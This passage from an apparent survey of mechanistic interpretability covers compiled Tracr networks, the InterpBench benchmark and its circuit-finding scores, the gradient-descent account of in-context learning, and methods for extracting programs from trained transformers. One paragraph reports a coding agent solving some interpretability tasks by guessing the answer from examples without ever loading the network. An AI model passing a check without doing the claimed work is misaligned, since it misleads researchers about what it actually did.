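The program never needs to distinguish a, b and c, so dropping them does no harm. The position numbers can overlap because a token has only one position. For example, three positions fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Reading along the direction of the correct position gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −1/2, which a ReLU turns into 0. The directions for "token x" and is_x also partly overlapped, probably because they carry almost the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions with the most variation, did not preserve the important variables in this way.

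Compression preserved the computation less closely in the sorting program, which uses the number of smaller tokens as each token's target position. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled model's, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the models store the target position. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a number in a single dimension.

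The compressed model thus appears to follow the same broad steps with a different encoding. This makes the compiler's account unreliable as an answer key, because an interpretability tool that correctly reported a numerical target position would be marked wrong. Compression also does not fully answer the original objection because, as Gupta and colleagues note, components that were entirely zero are still there.

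### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer from scratch and force its internals to match a known circuit. Their method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), begins by assigning each head and MLP of a Tracr model to a component in the same layer of the new transformer. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, while Tracr's models usually have one or two, so some heads are left without a counterpart. The training loss has three parts:

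loss = behaviour + interchange + w · strictness, with w between 0.4 and 10.

The fraction program can illustrate all three. For the input x, a, c, x, the right answer is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

1. The behaviour loss penalises the new transformer if it gives any other answer in a normal run.
2. The interchange loss applies the same intervention to both models. Suppose a second input is a, x, c, x, for which is_x is 0, 1, 0, 1. Copying these values into the Tracr model's run on the first input changes its answer to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Copying the output of the corresponding MLP in the new transformer has to produce the same answer.
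3. The strictness loss covers components without a counterpart. Copying their outputs from the second run must leave the answer at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

An earlier version of the method had only the first two parts. Training never intervened on components outside the intended circuit, so they could affect the output undetected. Gupta and colleagues found that they did, but that they had little effect in models trained with the strictness loss. Training continued until the new transformers passed every interchange and strictness test on the validation data.

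The collection has 86 models. Gupta and colleagues count 85 based on Tracr programs, which do things such as counting, sorting and matching. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection called TracrBench. The remaining task is indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Its circuit is a simplified version of one that other researchers had found in GPT-2. Later papers count 84 models based on Tracr programs and two for indirect object identification.

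To check whether the models are realistic, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on the same tasks. For the task they show, the SIIT model's weights were distributed much like the ordinary model's, while most of the Tracr model's weights were zero. They then ran ACDC at various thresholds on all three kinds of model, disabled the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the results for SIIT models correlated more closely with those for ordinary models than the results for Tracr models did. The circuits in SIIT models also seemed harder to find than those in Tracr models.

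These checks answer only part of the objection. The models are still tiny, each does a single task, and they have no layer normalisation because they inherit Tracr's architecture. Gupta and colleagues also found that some components outside the circuits mattered when they replaced activations with zero instead of values from another input. They note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

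SIIT does not always work. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used it on 30 more programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, and 21 of the trained models failed to reproduce their program's behaviour. In the original collection, they found one defective model and 48 whose circuits duplicated those of 8 others. Because of these duplicates, an average over the whole collection would count a few circuits many times.

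In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used SIIT to make 100 variants of each of six hand-built transformers. They used these variants to calibrate a measure of whether two networks use the same algorithm.

### Scores on known circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of their models. ACDC did best and clearly beat the version of Subnetwork Probing that masks whole components. Earlier comparisons on a handful of tasks had not shown a clear difference between the two.

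Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the separate effects of changing each edge, all at the same time. This is much faster than testing edges one by one, but EAP did poorly. A refined version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages gradients at several points between two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The benchmark may be unfair to gradient-based methods, since Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection.

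Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 16 models with duplicates removed, and added two methods. Graph Circuit Learning trains a neural network on known circuits from other models, then applies it to new models. PGExplainer, which they adapted from another field, trains a small network for each model to pick out edges that preserve the model's output. In the table, precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit that the method found. For both measures, the method may select no more edges than the true circuit has. The last column measures how far the selected circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

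| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Distance from model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

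(The first three columns of scores are medians and the last is a mean. Graph Circuit Learning uses one configuration for the AUROC and another for the other columns.)

ACDC and EAP-IG still lead, but plain EAP now does much better than in the 2024 comparison, which used a different selection of models. The order also depends on how the AUROC is calculated. The table's AUROC uses every possible score threshold. When Tan and colleagues used only ten fixed circuit sizes, the method they prefer, EAP-IG came first, with PGExplainer and Graph Circuit Learning behind it.

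The high AUROCs overstate how well the methods work. A typical circuit in this test contains only 5.7% of a model's edges, so a method can rank most of the irrelevant edges low and still have many errors among its top-ranked edges. When each method selected as many edges as the true circuit contains, none typically found more than about 60% of the true edges. Even on these small, single-task transformers, a researcher who relied on any of these tools would often get an incomplete circuit.

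The last column matters because it is the only one researchers can calculate for an ordinary language model, whose true circuit they don't know. In these results, it is a poor guide to how well a method finds the true circuit. Subnetwork Probing on edges ranks second for preserving behaviour but second to last on AUROC. EAP ranks third on AUROC but second to last for preserving behaviour.

### Comparing the rankings with those on language models

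*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) provide some data on this in *MIB*, where they ran ten methods on indirect object identification in one SIIT model with a known circuit and in several ordinary language models. The table gives the AUROC for the known circuit (higher is better) and the distance from the model's behaviour for GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better).

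| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, gradients along activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimised replacements | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Trained mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacements from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, gradients along inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
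| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution to components, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Attribution to components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The best method on the known circuit is also the best on Qwen and nearly the best on GPT-2, but the full rankings of the ten methods agree less consistently. Calculated from these scores, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) is about 0.65 between the known circuit and Qwen, and about zero between the known circuit and GPT-2. The correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen is also only about 0.5, so a ranking from one trained model doesn't transfer reliably to another either, and the artificial model may not be the main problem. The comparison is rough because it involves a single known circuit, two different measures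 and several near-ties.

Exact patching accounts for much of the disagreement with the GPT-2 results. It measures the true effect of changing each edge, which EAP only estimates. It gave the most faithful circuits on GPT-2, a naturally trained model, but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, because it is so slow, and that testing edges one at a time can miss what several do together. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test and argue that methods that fail on it won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. Exact patching's failure on a model of this kind and success on GPT-2 count against that claim, although GPT-2 is far from state of the art.

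The benchmark has since become a competition. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the entries that did particularly well at finding circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose effects were unstable.

The way researchers train a test model could matter as much as what it computes. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 61 language models that researchers trained to behave unusually, using seven different methods. How easy the models were to interpret depended strongly on the method, even though the behaviours were equally pronounced. More realistic methods often made the models harder to interpret. None of these models are compiled, but SIIT is also an unusual way to train a network, so a tool's score on InterpBench may partly reflect the training method.

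### Explaining what the components do

After finding a circuit, researchers still need to work out what each component does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether AI agents can do this. They labelled each of the 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits with one of five roles, such as detecting a token or averaging over positions. An agent receives a circuit and a few inputs with their outputs. It inspects each component, proposes an explanation and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts. Known programs are particularly useful here because an agent asked about a famous circuit in GPT-2 might remember the published answer.

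Khan and colleagues then gave three of the models a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The researchers used their own interventions to work out the reference answers for the circuit's ten components.

| Model | Correct role, known circuits | Correct description of the task, known circuits | Components explained correctly in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
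| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | – |

Gemini described the tasks best on the known circuits and did worst on Llama. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer when the component's activity only correlated with the answer. The Llama circuit includes components that look important, but changing them has little effect. The InterpBench circuits that Khan and colleagues used contain only components that the program needs, so an agent can't make this mistake on them. Ten components from one circuit are too few for a reliable ranking, but they revealed a weakness that the larger test missed.

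An agent can give a correct explanation without having found it in the network. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks without their prescribed procedure. It described about 77% of them correctly, as often as the structured agent did. But it carried out an intervention in only 15 cases, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without ever loading the network. Without a check on the procedure, those guesses would have counted as successful interpretability.

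Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written by AI systems could supply more varied test cases than Tracr, but they note that someone would still have to show that these cases are relevant to trained networks. Their own results suggest that success on written networks may not carry over to trained ones. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both translated Astra's Breakout network into Python, even when they weren't told that it played a game. Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games and asked Astra to describe the networks from their weights. Astra recovered where things were on the board, which a simple heatmap of the weights also shows, but it mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did.

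## From constructions to trained weights: searching for and extracting programs

A construction can also serve as a hypothesis about how a trained network works. If hand-set weights solve a task by one method, training may have found the same method, and the construction shows an analyst which matrices to inspect and which activations to change to test this. The alternative is to extract a program from the trained weights without guessing it in advance.

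### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

The best-documented hypothesis of this kind concerns in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) constructed an attention layer that learns from such examples by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks.

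Each token holds an input x and its target y, and the task is to find a matrix W that turns every x into its y. One step of gradient descent on the squared error changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ,

where N is the number of examples and η is the learning rate. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a test input after one step is

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_test).

This is a sum of values weighted by dot products, which is what attention without the softmax computes. The construction therefore uses x as both key and query and −y as the value, and multiplies the result by η/N. Because of the minus sign, the layer subtracts what the updated W already predicts from each example's target, so the next layer can take another step on the remaining error. The test token's target starts at 0 and accumulates the negative of the prediction.

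Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so y is always 2x, the test input is 3, and η is 0.2:

| Token | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Example 2 | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Test | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −4.5) |

In the first layer, the test token receives −0.1·(2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = −3. Ordinary gradient descent moves W from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, so it also predicts 3 and then 4.5. With more layers, the prediction approaches the correct answer, 6.

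von Oswald and colleagues then trained single attention layers without softmax on random problems of this type, each with ten examples of ten input numbers. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer with the same loss. The trained layer also got worse in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training, so the two agreed on errors as well as on successes.

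This is a very close match. However, according to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that the optimal network in a setting like this takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which can take larger steps in some directions than in others. A layer that trained well therefore had to end up near the construction.

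The comparison needed more adjustment for deeper networks. A two-layer looped network beat plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues could match it only with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x, where X holds all the inputs and γ is a number they tuned. For five separate layers, they tuned a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in total. The behaviour then matched almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. Each tuned number makes agreement easier to achieve, so the agreement is less informative. The alignment was worse with softmax and layer normalisation than in the linear networks.

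The construction did draw attention to a step it needs, because it assumes that x and y share a token, whereas examples in ordinary text spread them over several. When von Oswald and colleagues put x and y in separate tokens, a two-layer network reached the loss of one gradient step, not two. Just before its performance jumped, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. That layer probably learned to copy each y next to its x, much as the first head in an induction circuit copies the previous token.

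### The dispute over pretrained models

von Oswald and colleagues suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, though they expected gradient descent to be only part of the explanation. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the evidence comes from networks trained on nothing but regression problems, while language models train on text. They also point out that the constructed weights contain the factor η/N, which changes with the number of examples and becomes infinite when there are none.

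They also argue that the construction's query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, whereas LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer values near zero. This argument is less convincing because the construction only requires certain products of matrices to have the right form. Rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing the computation. A model could also run the algorithm in a small part of its residual stream.

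The order of the examples provides stronger evidence. Gradient descent on the whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so their order cannot matter. When Shen and colleagues reordered eight examples from a news classification task, LLaMA's predictions changed, and they changed more than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same examples with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can depend on order. This rules out exact gradient descent on the whole set.

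Shen and colleagues also compared prompting LLaMA with fine-tuning it on the same one to eight examples, and the two methods changed the model's predictions differently. Fine-tuning reached only 42% accuracy with eight news examples and 69% with 512. But they fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer, whereas W in the construction is a small implicit model that exists only during the forward pass. They acknowledge that they could not search every part of LLaMA for such a model, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

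Later work offers evidence for both sides. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) describes an argument by Zhou and colleagues (2025) that in-context learning responds to errors, because unexpected sentence structures influence a model's later output more than expected ones. Gradient descent has this property, since its update is proportional to the error. On the other side, *Learning without training* (2025) cites a finding that randomly labelling the examples does not dramatically reduce performance. A model that fitted W to its prompt would learn the random labels. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites work by Yin and Steinhardt in which larger models relied mainly on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole. This seems more like recognising a familiar task than learning a new one.

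Behaviour alone may not settle the question. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning behaves like gradient descent and also like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples. The construction's formula shows how both can be true. When W is zero, a single layer sums the known targets, weighted by their similarity to the test input, which statisticians call kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues note this, and argue that the smoothing view no longer holds with more layers.

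An intervention between layers could distinguish the two. In the example above, the second gradient step uses the remaining errors, 1 and 2. If an analyst changes the first error to 2, the final prediction should rise from 4.5 to 4.8. The prediction would not change in a network whose second layer used the original targets instead.

Constructions also exist for learning rules other than gradient descent. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) sets attention weights to imitate a reinforcement learning method that counts higher-scoring outputs more heavily. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. Such resemblances are easy to find because attention and many learning rules both compute weighted sums.

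### Training networks that convert to code

Researchers can avoid guessing what a trained network computes by constraining it before training, so that its weights can only encode a readable program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced this approach. Each part of the network learns which variables to read, and it writes its result to a new place in the residual stream instead of adding it to what is already there. The choices of variables start as soft mixtures, which gradient descent can adjust, and harden during training until each one is definite. A fixed procedure then translates the network into code. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes this approach as the reverse of Tracr.

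The constraint limits what the network can compute. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (*Weights to Code*, 2026) point out that such programs typically work with categories or a finite grid of values. Their design, the Discrete Transformer, keeps the definite choices but allows real numbers. Its residual stream is a list of single numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP computes a new number from two others. The output is a weighted sum of all the numbers on the list.

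After training, Zhang and colleagues extract a program in three steps:

1. They check each attention head for two patterns. It may always read from a fixed distance back, or it may pick the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. In their experiments, heads that fitted neither pattern turned out to be redundant or negligible.
2. They record the inputs and outputs of each small MLP and run symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits the data.
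3. They start from the output, drop variables with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its formula until only the input is left.

For a task where the answer is 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted program, lightly tidied, is:

```
V0 = current bit
V1 = previous bit
V2 = previous bit
V3 = 3.57 * (V0 - 0.41) * (V1 - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
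```

This is hard to recognise as XOR, but it multiplies out to very nearly V0 + V1 − 2·V0·V1, which is 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The network also fetched the previous bit twice, with two separate heads.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. The Discrete Transformer's worst results were 67% on a division task and 2% on one that simulates motion in a magnetic field. It also handled five tasks with real-valued answers, such as a moving average, to which MIPS does not apply. These rates somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes. They also warn that a computation over a whole sequence may need more layers as the sequence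 grows.

They could change which program the network learned by changing the constraints. To find the larger of two numbers, it normally computed x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Without MLPs, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number. In a task that simulates a spring, the network normally learned

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ.

When Zhang and colleagues hid the last two outputs, the model learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. This formula follows from the first if you replace yₜ₋₁ with its definition, so both are correct. The learned program therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task, and extracting one from a Discrete Transformer doesn't show what an ordinary transformer would have learned.

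### Decompiling ordinary transformers

Networks compiled from code are the easiest to turn back into code. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) generates random RASP programs, compiles them with Tracr, and trains a decompiler on the resulting pairs of programs and weights. A decompiler that works on compiled weights may not work on trained ones, and the same is true of interpretability tools.

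Huang and colleagues decompile small GPT-2-style transformers that they trained in the standard way. They first translate each network into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that keeps softmax attention. Each variable follows one path through the network, such as "token, as copied by head 1 of layer 1", so its dimensions stand for tokens or positions instead of arbitrary directions. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, but the resulting program can be very long. A one-layer network with four heads becomes 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes 16,201,616 lines.

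The second step removes lines that have little effect on the output and replaces the remaining matrices with simple named operations where possible. For finding the most frequent token, both of these networks shrank to the same three-line program. It averages over all tokens to get each token's share, then outputs the token with the largest share. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of random inputs up to length 150. The networks had trained only on inputs up to length 50.

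| Task | Networks they could decompile | Networks they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 1 or 4 layers, 4 heads | – |
| Sort | 1 layer, 1 or 4 heads | – |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 2 layers, 1 head | 4 layers, 4 heads |
| Copy backwards, no repeated tokens | 2 or 4 layers, 1 head | 2 layers, 4 heads |
| Copy, two tokens that repeat | None | 4 layers, 4 heads |
| Parity | None | 4 layers, 4 heads |
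| Addition | None | 4 layers, 2 heads |

(Heads are per layer.) All the networks in the last column also failed on longer inputs. For eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues could decompile a network that generalised. Of 17 formal languages, 14 had a network that generalised, and they could decompile 9 of those 14 networks.

The copying program is the clearest support for treating constructions as hypotheses about trained models, because it turned out to be induction, the mechanism that Zhou and colleagues had written in RASP-L for the same task. The sorting program writes the list out in order, and at each step its attention favours the smallest number larger than the last one written. The textbook RASP program instead counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, but its task is also different, since it has to place all tokens at once.

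A failed decompilation is hard to interpret because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, their method can miss a short program that exists. In most failures, the obstacle was layer normalisation, which no linear operation could replace without changing the network's answers. These failures included five languages on which the networks worked perfectly at every length. For brackets nested up to a fixed depth, the method worked at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, although a simple program should be possible there too.

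They also trained ten networks for each of eight tasks with different random seeds. The table shows six of these:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More frequent of two bits | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
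| Three interleaved bit sequences | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row is an exception to the pattern that only networks that generalise can be decompiled. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs from networks that failed on long inputs, so the link between generalisation and simple programs is strong but has exceptions.

The method currently applies only to networks that use one type of position encoding and are trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could describe an entire language model, but think such programs might describe parts of one.

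### When two programs count as the same

The seven circuits for finding the most frequent token could share one program, because circuits, unlike programs, specify which heads and layers carry out the computation. The four programs for copying without repeated pairs pose a harder problem, because the networks seem to have learned different methods for the same task.

Evidence from within a single network can be ambiguous. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) found several circuits and several algorithms that passed the same tests. It showed that both main strategies of interpretability can leave more than one answer, whether an analyst finds a circuit first and then explains it or proposes an algorithm first and then looks for it.

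Sun and Toneva try to compare the explanations of two networks without naming the program either one runs. They call two explanations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To estimate equivalence, they make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation intact. They then check whether a network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variants or to those of the other network. They measure closeness by how well linear transformations can map each set of vectors to the other, so rotating the residual stream makes no difference.

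If the two networks share an explanation, a network's own variant should win only about half of these comparisons. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the variant wins half of them and 0 if it wins them all. For example, 11 wins in 20 comparisons give a congruity of 0.9.

Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for this task, four that sort the list and two that count. The score was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. It therefore reflects how similar two programs are, as well as whether they are the same.

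On indirect object identification in ordinary language models, average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found different mechanisms in GPT-2 and Pythia, although two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against a GPT-2 model. If the result holds up, an analyst could study a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

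A congruity score that is high in one experiment may mean less in another. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's general next-word prediction with its identification of parts of speech, congruity was 0.48, slightly above the average for two different sorting programs. The linear measure may also be too strict about how variables are encoded. A linear map can turn a variable stored with one dimension per value into a single number, but it cannot do the reverse. The compiled sorting model and its compressed version seem to store their target positions in these two ways, so they might score as if they ran different programs.

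### Evidence that a model runs a program

To show that a trained model runs a given program, an analyst first needs a program complete enough to work on its own. Mehta and colleagues tested for this by asking an AI agent to describe each of their hand-written transformers in at most 200 words, then giving only the description and the task to a fresh session, which rebuilt the network. On the 13 algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network was perfectly accurate, but a capable agent can solve these tasks without help, so the networks' sizes are more informative. Rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks rebuilt without a description had 2,043 times as many. The descriptions evidently conveyed much of the design, though a network of similar size could still work differently.

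The program should also reproduce the model's mistakes. All correct programs for a task give the same answers, so matching the model's correct answers cannot distinguish between them. Predicting how the model fails on unusually long or large inputs is a harder test, which gradient descent passed for the single attention layer.

Interventions are most useful where rival programs would produce different results. A network that checks a list by sorting it must store the sorted list somewhere, whereas a network that counts has no such list. If the network sorts, changing one entry of the stored list from 3 to 2 should make it reject a valid input. The analyst should also alter everything outside the proposed program and confirm that the answer stays the same, because a second mechanism may contribute to it.

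The claim also needs a stated range of inputs, because it can be true for some inputs and false for others. For example, the network that Wu and colleagues trained on variable assignments follows the chain of assignments on most programs but uses a shortcut when the answer is on the first line.

Even with all this evidence, the analyst has identified a group of equivalent programs rather than one specific program. Two programs that differ only in the order of independent steps, or in which head fetches a value, may be impossible to distinguish, and the difference may not be important. A difference in encoding matters to someone who wants to edit a stored value, but not to someone who only wants to predict the model's answers.

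The single linear attention layer meets this standard better than any other trained network discussed here, because its weights match the constructed ones almost entry by entry. Huang and colleagues' programs come next, since they survive causal pruning and work well beyond the training length, but a program that passes at the 90% threshold may still disagree with its network on one input in ten. For gradient descent in pretrained language models, researchers have so far mostly compared behaviour, and nobody has yet identified the weights that hold W.
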